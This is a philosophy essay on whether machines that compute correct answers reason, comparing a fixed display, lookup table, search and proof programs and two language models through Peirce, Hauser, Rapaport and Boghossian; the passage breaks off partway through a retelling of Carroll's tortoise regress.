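# Does a machine that computes the right answer reason?

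## Six machines that name the smallest perfect number

Philosophers of mind ask whether a machine that gets a right answer has *reasoned* its way there, and the question has lately come to apply to commercial products. AI companies sell what they call reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and some of these now do mathematics that professionals find hard. In May 2026 one such model, from OpenAI, solved a famous open research problem at the first attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions this result but treats the science of what these systems are doing as far from settled.

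Few people can follow a research proof well enough to judge how its author found it, so a much smaller problem, finding the smallest perfect number, is a better place to start. The answer is 6. At least six different machines can give that answer, and some of them have almost nothing else in common.

### Finding the answer

A perfect number is a whole number equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself. One can find the smallest by checking each whole number in turn, starting at 1.

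| Number | Proper divisors | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |

*A001065 Sum of proper divisors (or aliquot parts) of n*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, begins with the same sums. After 6, the next number there that equals the sum of its proper divisors is 28.

The word "smallest" carries more than it seems to. That 6 is perfect is a claim about one number, and a line of arithmetic settles it. That 6 is the *smallest* perfect number is also a claim about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Writing $s(n)$ for the sum of the proper divisors of $n$, the full claim is

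$$s(6) = 6, \quad \text{and} \quad s(n) \neq n \ \text{ for every whole number } n \text{ from 1 to 5.}$$

Someone who checks 6 and stops there has the right answer and only part of the grounds for it.

### Four simple machines

The *fixed display* is a panel that takes no input and shows only a 6. This is the correct answer if someone wants to know the smallest perfect number, and also if they want to know how many sides a hexagon has.

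The *table* is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible question with its answer, so the machine works nothing out when a question comes in. Its rows might give 6 for the smallest perfect number, 28 for the next, and then 496 and 8128, the four that the ancient Greeks knew. If whoever filled in the rows made a mistake, the machine repeats it. MacTutor's *Perfect numbers*, a history of the subject, describes a list of ten supposedly perfect numbers by the mathematician Ibn Fallus, who died in 1239. The last three are wrong, but a machine loaded with his list would deliver the eighth number in exactly the way it delivers the first. Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, which defends the idea that suitably programmed computers can understand symbols, begins with the same sort of device. It points out that filing cabinets hold information but understand nothing.

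The *search program* tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first success. In the programming language Python it takes four lines:

```python
n = 1
while sum(d for d in range(1, n // 2 + 1) if n % d == 0) != n:
    n = n + 1
print(n)
```

The long line adds up the proper divisors of `n`. It tries every `d` from 1 to half of `n` (no proper divisor is larger than half) and keeps those that divide `n`. The Algorithms, a public collection of short programs, has a function that computes the sum the same way. If the sum differs from `n`, the program adds 1 to `n` and tries again. It finds 6 after nine divisions.

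The *proof program* proves in formal arithmetic that 6 is the smallest perfect number. Formal arithmetic is a language with symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, together with axioms and rules for deriving new lines from old ones. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The program first derives that 1, 2 and 3 divide 6, that 4 and 5 do not (4 fails because 4 × 1 is less than 6 and 4 × 2 is more), and that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. It then derives that every positive whole number below 6 is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that none of these equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The last line is the theorem, and the program prints the number named in it.

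The search program and the proof program may not be very different. Suppose the search program keeps a record as it runs: 1 gives 0, no; 2 gives 1, no; and so on up to 6 gives 6, yes, stop. The same arithmetic can be read as the trace of a calculation that happened to halt at 6, or as a *proof by exhaustion*, which splits a claim into finitely many cases and checks every one.

The search program's record, unlike the proof program's, has no line stating that it covers every case. The list is complete because the loop starts at 1 and goes up by 1, and a reader has to understand the loop to see that. If someone changes the first line to `n = 6`, the program still prints 6. Its record then supports the claim that 6 is perfect but not the claim that no smaller number is, and nothing in the output shows this.

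### Euclid's rule

Nobody who knows the subject well would stop at checking small numbers one by one. In about 300 BC Euclid proved a rule that produces perfect numbers. In the modern notation of Clark University's *Proposition 36*, an annotated edition of his proof, it comes to this: if $2^p - 1$ is prime, then

$$2^{p-1}(2^p - 1)$$

is perfect. With $p = 2$ the rule gives 2 × 3 = 6, with $p = 3$ it gives 4 × 7 = 28, and $p = 5$ and $p = 7$ give 496 and 8128.

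The proof is short. Let $q$ be the prime $2^p - 1$, which equals the sum $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{p-1}$. Because $q$ is prime, the proper divisors of $2^{p-1}q$ are the powers of two from 1 to $2^{p-1}$, which add up to $q$, and the numbers $q, 2q, 4q, \dots, 2^{p-2}q$, which add up to $(2^{p-1} - 1)q$. The total is $2^{p-1}q$, the number itself. For 6, the first group is 1 and 2, and the second is just 3. The rule fails if $2^p - 1$ is not prime. For example, $p = 4$ gives 8 × 15 = 120, whose proper divisors add up to 240.

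Euclid's rule explains why 6 is perfect, while the search program only finds that it is. The rule also gives perfect numbers that a search upwards from 1 would take very long to reach. It does not show that 6 is the smallest, because on its own it doesn't rule out a smaller perfect number that it misses. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that every even perfect number comes from Euclid's rule, but no one has proved that there are no odd ones, so a mathematician who has both theorems still has to check 1, 3 and 5.

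Someone can also give a string of correct answers while holding a mistaken idea of the subject. Around AD 100 Nicomachus of Gerasa asserted, without proof, that the nth perfect number has n digits and that perfect numbers end alternately in 6 and 8. Both patterns fit the first four, 6, 28, 496 and 8128. According to MacTutor, he probably had little more to go on than those four cases and the rule. The fifth perfect number, 33,550,336, has eight digits, and the sixth ends in 6 as the fifth does, but questions about the first four would not have exposed either error.

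### Two language models

The other two machines are language models, which are closer to what people now mean by AI. The *one-pass model* answers "6" at once. The *stepwise model* writes out steps, checks them and can run code before it answers.

A language model is a neural network, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, single symbols). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text is called pre-training. For its GPT-5.2 model, OpenAI lists publicly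 available internet material, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Further training turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. To produce an answer, the model generates one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Since "6" can be a single token, one pass through the network can produce the answer, which is why this machine is called the one-pass model. Internet text states many times that 6 is the smallest perfect number, so the model can predict the answer correctly without adding up divisors, though it might add them up.

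A reasoning model starts out the same way and then goes through a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them (for mathematics, often just by checking the final answer), and training makes the kind of text found in the successful attempts more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, lists both pre-training and reinforcement learning among the ingredients. The trained model writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, an article on an Italian technology site, explains that each step goes back into the model along with the original question, so the steps help to build the answer. They may not describe the model's internal calculations, though. Extra writing also doesn't always help. In *The Illusion of Thinking*,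 Farajtabar (2025) gave reasoning and standard models from mid-2025 the same amount of computing on puzzles of graded difficulty, and the standard models did better on the easiest puzzles. The term "reasoning model" comes from the industry and isn't evidence that these models reason.

To find the smallest perfect number, the stepwise model might write out the six rows of the table above. It might just as well write the four-line search program, run it and report the result. In that case ordinary code does the divisions, while the model chooses what code to write and turns the printed 6 into an answer.

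### Three questions about one answer

It helps to ask separately whether a machine computes, whether it reasons, and whether it means anything by its answer, because it is possible to do some of these without the others. For example, a child whose teacher has told her that 6 is the smallest perfect number may mean something by "6" when she repeats it, even though she has not worked anything out.

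*Computation* is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or physical states according to a rule that can be stated exactly. The definition needs to be strict because a loose one would include everything. *Computationalism*, a paper on computational explanation, notes that any system that changes state can be described as computing the function that describes its behaviour, so an object lowered into water would be computing Archimedes's principle. By the definition above, the fixed display does not compute, since nothing in it changes. The table computes in a thin sense, because it matches a question to a row, but no step in this involves divisors. The code, circuit or weights of each of the other four machines show that it computes something, but it is harder to say what. The one-pass model carries out a vast number of multiplications, for example, and finding out whether any group of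 these amounts to adding 1, 2 and 3 takes experiments on its insides. There is also a philosophical difficulty. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks whether an algorithm is purely a matter of what happens inside the machine or must include a purpose in the world outside. The answer determines whether the search program should be described as manipulating symbols or as looking for perfect numbers.

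*Reasoning*, or inference, is arriving at a conclusion from premises, and the dispute is over what it requires beyond computation. Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. "Sound" is probably too strict, since people who reason badly still reason. The rest of the description fits the proof program very well and, read generously, could also cover the search program's record. Many philosophers would object that a reasoner must also take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. Paul Boghossian named this requirement the taking condition.

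The missing element sounds a lot like *understanding*, a looser word for a grasp of the subject that goes beyond any one answer. Plough's *Computers Can’t Do Math* (2024), an essay which denies that machines even add, has a good example. To subtract 999,999,999,999,998 from 999,999,999,999,999, most people notice that only the last digits differ, and subtract 8 from 9. A programmer can give a computer the same shortcut, but the essay argues that recognizing the shortcut is valid is the special part. The `n = 6` version of the search program illustrates this. A person who saw why the search has to begin at 1 would object to the change, but the program runs regardless. It is less clear that the point applies to the stepwise model, which can write an objection if someone shows it the altered code.

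One way to test whether a machine reasons is to alter the problem. If the task is instead to find the smallest number whose proper divisors add up to *more* than the number itself, the answer is 12, whose proper divisors add up to 16. The fixed display still shows 6, the table needs a new row, and the search program needs a programmer to change `!=` to `<=`. How well the language models handle such changes has to be tested. Good performance is not decisive, because a big enough table could hold the altered questions too, so researchers also look inside the models and test whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer (their *faithfulness*). Solving an unsolved problem rules out a stored answer, since no one had one to store, but not every other explanation that falls short of reasoning. A search program that found an odd perfect number would settle a question more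 than two thousand years old, but few people would credit it with more insight than it shows in stopping at 6.

Whether a machine means anything by its answer is a question about *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief about 6 is about 6. The term doesn't refer specifically to doing things on purpose. The 6 on the fixed display is about a number at least in the sense that a printed page is about its subject, because people made it and read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to original intentionality, which a system has in its own right. Some philosophers hold that nobody can infer anything from premises that mean nothing to them. If they are right, we can't settle whether a machine reasons until we settle whether it means anything by its answer. Sloman thinks even ordinary computers have a good part of what makes up human understanding,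 and that arguing over whether they *really* understand is arguing over definitions. Experiments help less here than with reasoning, since the two sides can agree about everything a machine prints. The evidence comes more from how the machine came to use the numeral, what the numeral is connected to, and thought experiments about which of those connections matter.

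## Arguments that even a calculator reasons

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of names. According to *Logical Machines* (Amini, 2008), Hobbes found support for this in Blaise Pascal's adding machine, although Pascal's sister praised the machine for getting certain results without any reasoning.

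Two centuries later, some machines did logic instead of sums. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used them in *Logical Machines* to ask how much thinking a machine could do and how much it must leave to a living mind. His answer in that article was very generous to machines, but he gave a much stricter one in a manuscript he never published.

### The machines of Jevons and Marquand

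William Stanley Jevons, an English economist and logician, finished his machine in 1869. It looked like a very small upright piano. Four letters each stand for a property, capital if it is present and lowercase if it is absent, which gives sixteen combinations, from ABCD to abcd. The operator enters premises on the keys, and the machine removes from its display every combination the premises rule out.

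Peirce works through the premises "All D is C" and "All C is B". For illustration, B can stand for "even", C for "a multiple of 6" and D for "a multiple of 12". The letter A appears in neither premise, so the eight combinations of the other three letters are enough.

| Combination | What rules it out | A number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| BCD | nothing | 12 |
| BCd | nothing | 6 |
| BcD | All D is C | none |
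| Bcd | nothing | 2 |
| bCD | All C is B | none |
| bCd | All C is B | none |
| bcD | All D is C | none |
| bcd | nothing | 1 |

Four combinations remain (eight on the real machine, where each appears once with A and once with a). The only one of the four that contains D also contains B, so all D is B, which means that every multiple of 12 is even.

But the machine displays only the combinations that remain, not the conclusion "All D is B". The operator has to look through them for the conclusion, which Peirce thought was harder than drawing it without the machine. He much preferred the machine of Allan Marquand, a former student of his. History Computer's *The New Logical Machine of Marquand* describes it as a cedar box of rods, levers, catgut strings and springs. For a simple syllogism it needs two presses of the keys, each followed by a pull on a cord, while Jevons's machine needs ten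 movements. It also arranges the combinations so that the operator can see the result at a glance. But it still only lists what is possible, and the operator has to draw the conclusion.

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley concluded from this that the machines do not infer. In a passage Amini quotes, he says that reading the conclusion off the machine "is to some extent making it". This describes these two machines fairly, but the step they leave out is also mechanical. Peirce suggested adding displays to Marquand's machine that would each ignore one or more of the letters, which would have been enough to remove the terms that don't belong in the conclusion. The last line of the proof program's output is the theorem itself, so no such step remains. Bradley also required that the operation be performed "ideally". Amini takes this to mean "in a mind" and complains, with some justice, that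 Bradley has then assumed what he set out to show.

### Why every machine might count as a reasoner

Peirce says that all reasoning machines work on a very simple principle. An argument depends on some relation among the things it is about, and the builder must be able to set up the same general relation among the parts of the machine.

His example is the argument "if A then B; if B then C; therefore if A then C". Suppose that pressing lever A always pushes down lever B, and that pressing B always pushes down C. Then C goes down whenever A does, although nobody has connected them directly. The push passes along the levers as truth passes along the two conditionals, so anyone who builds in the premises also builds in the conclusion. The search program works on the same principle. One number divides another when the division leaves no remainder, and the computer's circuits go into one state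 if the remainder is zero and another if it isn't.

Peirce thinks people do substantially the same thing in their heads. We construct an image that satisfies certain conditions, then observe what else is true of it. In algebra we do this on paper, using conventional rules for the marks. In a machine, the laws of nature take the place of those rules. He infers that *every* machine is a reasoning machine, in so far as the relations between its parts involve other relations that nobody expressly intended. He adds that it is "no figure of speech" to call a chemist's flasks logical machines.

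This is hard to accept. Amini asks whether a steam engine works out a thermodynamics problem with every revolution, and cites the philosopher John Searle's similar question about whether a nail computes how far it will travel into the board. Peirce does not seem to have seen this as a problem. In a later text that Amini also quotes, he says that a logical machine reasons no more than any other machine, and differs only in applying a very simple principle in a complicated way.

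Peirce's argument explains how a physical process can reliably end in the conclusion that follows from the premises, with nothing further to guide it. A mind isn't needed to get from "all D is C" and "all C is B" to the right set of survivors. But we ordinarily use the word "reasoning" to distinguish some processes from others, and a sense of the word that includes kettles can't do that. It has the same fault as the loose sense of "computation" in which an object lowered into water computes Archimedes's principle.

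### Two weaknesses

Peirce did find a difference between machines and people. He says that all machines have two "inherent impotencies".

One limit Peirce saw in machines is that they have no initiative. A machine can't find its own problems or choose between different possible procedures. His example is a theorem of projective geometry about ten straight lines. The proof starts from a few premises and each step is very simple, but there are 70 or 80 steps, and he couldn't see how a machine would find its way through them. He did not consider this a defect, since we want machines to do our business and not their own. He says we no more want an original machine than the trustees of an American college would want an original professor, and he gives the balloon as an example of a machine with too much initiative.

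The other is that a machine can do only what its builder designed it to do. The logical machines could handle only a few letters, while a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always handle more.

Neither weakness has held up well as a claim about all machines. The second comes from comparing a machine on its own with a person who has paper, and Peirce admits that the unaided mind is limited too. Amini points out that the limit on symbols comes from limited memory, which can be extended, and that Charles Babbage had already designed a programmable machine, the analytical engine, that was not restricted to one kind of task. Peirce mentions that engine in his first paragraph but does not seem to have realized how much it weakened his argument.

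Jevons's and Marquand's machines deal with properties that a thing has or lacks on its own. They can't express the claim that 6 is the smallest perfect number, because "divides" and "smaller than" relate one number to another. Peirce thought building a machine for the logic of relations would be easy enough. But in that logic the same premises lead to many different conclusions, depending on how one combines them. He therefore expected the machine to be like a hand-loom, with a person choosing each move, until someone worked out how to make it run like a Jacquard loom, which weaves its pattern automatically. By 1894 he had become more pessimistic. Legris and Olezza (2024), in *Mechanisms, Deduction, and Semiosis*, quote him as saying that the higher kinds of deduction need a living choice that is beyond any conceivable machine.

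Amini reads such remarks as an early glimpse of a theorem that Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s, though he concedes that the remarks are ambiguous. Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in the logic of relations, whether it is provable. This is weaker than what Peirce said in 1894. A program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, though it might take far too long to be useful. But no program can recognize every unprovable statement as unprovable, and nobody has shown that people can either.

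### The machine that grinds out arithmetic

Peirce gives the stricter answer in *Reasoning and Instinct*, an incomplete, undated manuscript known as MS 831. It is probably later than the 1887 article, because one of its examples concerns the mortality of "Aquinaldo", presumably Emilio Aguinaldo, the Filipino leader who became famous in the United States in 1898.

Peirce observes that mathematicians have deduced the whole of higher arithmetic, with its hundreds of theorems, from six assumptions about number. The logical machines of his day could not do this, but he thinks logic has advanced so far that it is "a mere question of expense" to build a machine that would prove all the known theorems of arithmetic and go on to new ones faster than mathematicians were finding them. He then asks whether we should call it a reasoning machine.

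Peirce argues that a word like "reasoning" is a valuable instrument, so we should draw its boundaries wherever they make it most useful. If a machine did everything that the mind accomplishes in reasoning, withholding the word merely because the machine wasn't conscious would waste a good instrument. He therefore doesn't think the answer depends on whether the machine is conscious or reaches its results in the way we do. Instead, he looks for the distinction that we need the word to make.

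He finds it by comparing reasoning with following a rule of thumb. In both, we start with a representation of some state of things and produce another representation of it. Someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without having learned the reason for it does this too. But she can't tell from the rule whether it is right for the case in hand, and if it isn't, she goes "hopelessly astray". For example, someone who has memorized Euclid's formula for perfect numbers, but not the condition about primes, can't tell from the formula that two of its results, 6 and 28, are perfect and another, 120, is not.

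Peirce says that a person who is really reasoning is "not wedded" to her method. She approves of it deliberately, but is always ready to re-examine and improve it, and to criticize her own criticism. He applies the same standard to machines. Even if a machine correctly works out every possible conclusion from its premises, it is not, strictly speaking, a reasoning machine unless it was built to correct any defect in itself. We would have to examine the machine ourselves to be assured that its conclusions are right.

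One can test the proof program by giving it a faulty rule that lets it derive that 4 divides 6. The divisors of 6 now appear to be 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so the program will derive that 6 is not perfect. With its other rules, it may also still derive that 6 is perfect. A person who got both results would look for the mistake, but the program would just add them to its list.

### Is self-correction the right test?

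In *Peirce, Searle, and the Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Steven Ravett Brown objects that thermostats correct themselves but obviously don't have minds. This doesn't seem to work as an objection to the manuscript, because Peirce's test is about defects in the machine, and what a thermostat corrects is the temperature of the room. If its sensor reads two degrees too high, the thermostat will keep the room two degrees too cold for as long as it runs.

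Brown has a better point about programs that learn. They change their own methods, but they do so by a fixed learning rule, and Brown thinks Peirce would say that this disqualifies them. Peirce's manuscript is less clear, because he concedes there that self-criticism can never be complete, since the last act of criticism is always open to criticism. People have to stop somewhere too, so having a part of one's method that has not yet been reviewed can't be enough to disqualify a reasoner. Peirce asks for a continuing disposition to go back and review one's methods.

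He also treats reasoning as a matter of degree. After one of their favourite trees blew down, palm-swifts in Jamaica suddenly stopped nesting in palms and took over the swallows' nests on a public building. He says that such changes of habit "evince an element of self-criticism, and therefore of reasoning". If the swifts deserve some credit for reasoning, it's hard to see why a program that changes its method after failures should get none.

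A more serious worry is that Peirce's test may pick out something other than reasoning. A stubborn man might draw a valid conclusion from his premises but be unwilling ever to reconsider his method. Most of us would say that he reasoned, but Peirce has to say that, strictly speaking, he did not. The test is useful for deciding whether we can rely on a thinker without checking up on him ourselves, but a thinker could fail it and still have reached his conclusion by reasoning.

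### Whether the two texts conflict

Peirce's 1887 article says that every machine is a reasoning machine "in this point of view", while the manuscript says that even a machine that could prove every theorem of arithmetic might not be one "strictly speaking". The two statements seem to contradict each other, but Peirce qualified both, and the texts agree about what machines lack. According to the article, a machine can't choose between procedures, so it can't replace a bad procedure with a better one. Peirce treats this in the article as a weakness in a kind of reasoner, and in the manuscript as a reason for not calling the machine a reasoner.

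So we could reconcile them by saying that machines perform inferences, which we can judge valid or invalid, and that reasoning in the full sense also requires control over how one infers. Some of his later writing fits this. In 1902, according to Legris and Olezza, he said that calculating machines perform inferences, that these inferences are subject to the rules of logic, and that whether the machines have souls makes no difference to the inferences' correctness. In notes for his *Adirondack Summer School Lectures* (1905), he wrote that reasoning differs from the mere association of ideas only in being deliberate and controlled.

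The reconciliation isn't perfect, because Stjernfelt (2021) quotes a passage in which Peirce says that *inference* itself is "essentially deliberate, and self-controlled", and that unconscious, uncontrolled operations are a different thing even if they are otherwise exactly like inferences. This contradicts his 1902 remark unless he was using the word in two senses. His view of what machines do and what they lack was fairly steady, but he kept changing his mind about which words to use for it.

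### Hauser's pocket calculator

A century after Peirce's article, the philosopher Larry Hauser argued much more directly for a similar conclusion. His exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport is in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, a set of three short papers that they first presented at a 1991 meeting in Chicago. Hauser calls his calculator Cal.

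1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious. We all say that calculators add and subtract, and someone doing sums is surely thinking. The conclusion follows if "calculate" means the same in both premises. An opponent would naturally reply that it doesn't, and that Cal isn't really calculating because it lacks something that real calculating needs.

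Hauser's rule is that we must also test people for whatever ingredient the calculator is supposed to lack. If the test implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do, we should reject the test, because we know that other people think.

He applies this first to the objection from *consciousness*, that there is nothing it is like for Cal to add 2 and 9. He replies that nobody can observe consciousness in anyone else. If we decided who thinks by observing consciousness, we ought to have serious doubts about our friends and colleagues, and we don't. Rapaport accepts this reply, but it shows at most that we don't *detect* thinking by first detecting consciousness. Thinking might still require consciousness, and we might have good reasons to believe other people are conscious that don't apply to a calculator, such as that they have brains and histories like our own.

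The next objection is that computers lack autonomy because they can do only what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that we are any different. If we know it by introspection, each of us can vouch only for himself, and we are back to the problem of other minds. Without introspection, we can't even vouch for ourselves. Rapaport adds that if the objection means that a calculator's physical make-up determines what it does, the same may well be true of us, and if it means that calculators never do anything unexpected, it is false. For example, on many calculators you can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing × once and then pressing = repeatedly, which the manual often doesn't mention. This is a small example of what Peirce meant by relations between a machine's parts that nobody expressly intended.

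Leaving aside the objection that Cal's numerals mean nothing to it, which depends on what gives a sign its meaning, the last objection is about unity. Perhaps a thing can't think, or even calculate, unless it has enough other mental abilities and they are connected with one another. Cal can do only one thing. Hauser replies by imagining a laptop, Sparky, programmed to do arithmetic by exactly Cal's procedure. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can do other things. Hauser asks which other abilities are necessary and, above all, why. He adds that if he worked through Cal's procedure by hand, he would be calculating, so Cal must be calculating when it follows the same procedure.

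Peirce's self-criticism test satisfies Hauser's rule fairly well. We can check for self-criticism from outside by introducing a fault and watching what happens, and most people pass the test some of the time. When they fail, as with a rule of arithmetic whose reason they never learned, Peirce says explicitly that they aren't reasoning. This also challenges Hauser's last point, because a person who works through Cal's procedure by hand without knowing why it gives the right answer fits Peirce's description. Rapaport has a similar case, of someone who never learned to add but has instructions for pressing the buttons of a calculator. He says that she is adding when she presses them, yet she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how to add.

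### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport doesn't dispute that Cal calculates, but he thinks the first premise is a problem because "thinking" has a range of meanings. At the *minimal* end, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. The argument is sound in this sense, he says, but no more exciting than the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. At the *maximal* end, a thing thinks if it has all or most mental abilities, which is roughly what it would need to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a questioner couldn't tell it from a person. The first premise is false in this sense, because being able to do arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for that kind of thinking.

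Rapaport names two things that Cal would need to move up the range. The first is a set of linked abilities, which Sparky also lacks because its word processor has nothing to do with its calculator program. The second is a full theory of arithmetic. Cal can't reasonably be said to know what adding is, what the number 1 is, or how that number is related to the numeral "1". It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers. This is close to Peirce's complaint that a machine "cannot feed itself", but Rapaport thinks a suitable program could do all of these things.

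Hauser replies that the minimal claim is more interesting than Rapaport suggests, since well-known philosophers, including Searle and Fred Dretske, deny that calculators really add. He also objects to using the Turing test as a standard for thinking as people do, because it excludes animals. His cat can't pass it, but she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. Most importantly, he denies that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. If thinking comes in degrees, as Rapaport himself says, then Cal thinks in the same sense as we do, but much less.

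Hauser seems to be right about the word "thinks." Rapaport can't easily claim both that calculators differ from us in degree and that the word means something different when applied to them. But Rapaport still gets most of what he wanted, because someone who asks whether a machine thinks usually wants to know how much it can do and how well its parts work together, and differences of degree matter a great deal to that question.

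Both men may also have too easily granted the first premise, that calculating is thinking. It seems obvious because we imagine people calculating, and people generally have some idea of what they are working out and why the steps lead there. To apply to Cal, the premise must also hold for anything that executes the right algorithm, which is much less obvious. Hauser would say that following the same procedure is doing the same activity. Whether that is true is nearly the whole question, and his rule about equal treatment doesn't answer it.

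The argument also concludes only that Cal *thinks*, and thinking need not be reasoning, as daydreaming shows. To show that Cal *reasons*, the argument needs a stronger first premise, such as Peirce's 1902 remark that numerical computation is reasoning. But in his own manuscript, Peirce denies that anyone or anything computing by a rule it can't examine is reasoning.

### The six machines on both tests

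| Machine | Corrects defects in its own method (Peirce) | Minimal thinking (Rapaport) | Maximal thinking (Rapaport) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | No | No | No |
| Table | No | Doubtful | No |
| Search program | No | Yes | No |
| Proof program | No | Yes | No |
| One-pass model | Not while it answers | Probably | Open |
| Stepwise model | Some defects, if its checking is genuine | Yes | Open, and the best candidate |

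Peirce's 1887 standard would count almost everything discussed here as reasoning. The fixed display might be an exception, since none of its parts acts on another.

Rapaport discusses devices similar to the first two machines. He imagines cutting Cal down until it can add only 2 and 3, then replacing it with a piece of cardboard that has "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and finally with a sheet of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". He suspects that thinking stops around the point where a device that runs a program is replaced by a static text. If so, the fixed display doesn't think. The table is harder to classify because it does run, matching the question to a row. It does no arithmetic, but neither does a person who remembers that seven eights are 56, and we count remembering as a mental ability. By Hauser's rule, the table might then count as remembering. If that seems absurd, it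 is probably because we expect a person who remembers a fact to be able to do something else with it.

The search program and the proof program both do arithmetic, so they pass the minimal test, but neither detects faults in its own method. The search program would run as before if its first line were changed to `n = 6`. The proof program is essentially a small version of the machine in Peirce's manuscript. It contains the axioms of arithmetic, but Rapaport means more than that by a theory of arithmetic. The program can't set itself a new problem or connect the theorem it prints with six objects of any kind.

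Rapaport could object that Sparky's programs have nothing to do with each other. A language model uses the same weights for many abilities, including arithmetic, conversation and writing code, so this objection doesn't apply to it in any simple way. The abilities may still be less connected than they appear, and a model that can state the definition of a perfect number may not use it when it answers "6".

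Unlike the one-pass model, the stepwise model can check its method before it answers. If it writes a search that starts at 6, it can detect that the smaller numbers are missing from the code and start again from 1. This is the kind of repair Peirce asked for, provided that the written check actually causes the change. The repair doesn't extend to the model's weights, which stay the same while it works. If they contain a systematic error, it's usually the engineers who find it and retrain the model.

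## What turns a step of computation into an inference

Peirce's test of self-criticism concerns how a thinker manages her methods over time. Recent philosophers of inference mostly study the single step from premises to a conclusion. The standard example comes from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2014). He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The step is quick and takes little attention, but it is conscious, and it is something he does.

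The same step about numbers goes from "the proper divisors of 6 add up to 6" and "if they do, 6 is perfect" to "6 is perfect." Each account below is an attempt to explain what makes this an inference rather than just two thoughts followed by a third.

### Why it isn't enough for one thought to cause another

*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of its content. But he doesn't treat his own fun as evidence of suffering, and it would be silly to criticize his belief about suffering on the grounds that his fun doesn't support it.

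A logical connection between two thoughts isn't enough to make the step from one to the other an inference, though requiring one would rule out the depressive, whose two thoughts have none. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) describes someone who eats a banana every morning and spends her evenings looking forward to it. Eventually the thought that she will eat a banana tomorrow brings up, by habit alone, the thought that she will eat something yellow tomorrow. Anyone who knows that bananas are yellow could properly infer the second thought from the first, but she didn't. The one-pass model may be like her, printing "6" only because "6" so often follows that question in its training text.

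The German logician Gottlob Frege held that to infer is to make a judgment because one is aware that other truths justify it. Valaris explains in *What Reasoning Might Be* that this needs amending, because people also infer from false premises and from premises that don't support the conclusion. Boghossian's amended version, the *taking condition*, is that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion "because of that fact". In *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Nes lists different versions of the condition, on which the thinker regards the premises as good reasons for the conclusion, as supporting it, or as implying it.

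One argument that some such thought must be involved starts from G. E. Moore's observation that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) points out that inference has a similar paradox, as in "The proper divisors of 6 add up to 6, so 6 is perfect, but the first of these is no reason to believe the second." The paper proposes that theories of inference should have to explain this paradox instead of meeting the taking condition, though the condition explains it rather well. A purely causal account does not, since the depressive can say without oddity that his fun is no evidence of suffering.

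But most inferences don't seem to include a thought about support. Boghossian concedes this about the wet streets, and says that the taking is tacit, just as a long-term plan can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. He also wants his account to cover children. Jack, playing hide and seek, sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different one, because she wouldn't have left it where she was hiding. Jack may be too young to have any thoughts about what supports what. If we say that he has a tacit one anyway, the taking condition becomes easy to satisfy, and it's harder to explain why a machine couldn't satisfy it too. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that the condition may be coherent but argues that takings can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

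### Carroll's regress

The best-known problem for the condition comes from Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the Alice books. In 1895 he published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The version below uses perfect numbers instead of his example from geometry.

1. The tortoise accepts A, "The proper divisors of 6 add up to 6", and B, "If the proper divisors of 6 add up to 6, then 6 is perfect". It does not yet accept Z, "6 is perfect".
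2. Achilles protests that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise is happy to accept that as well, and asks him to write it down as a further premise, C.
3. The tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why it should accept Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He writes this down as D.
4. The tortoise accepts D, and asks again.

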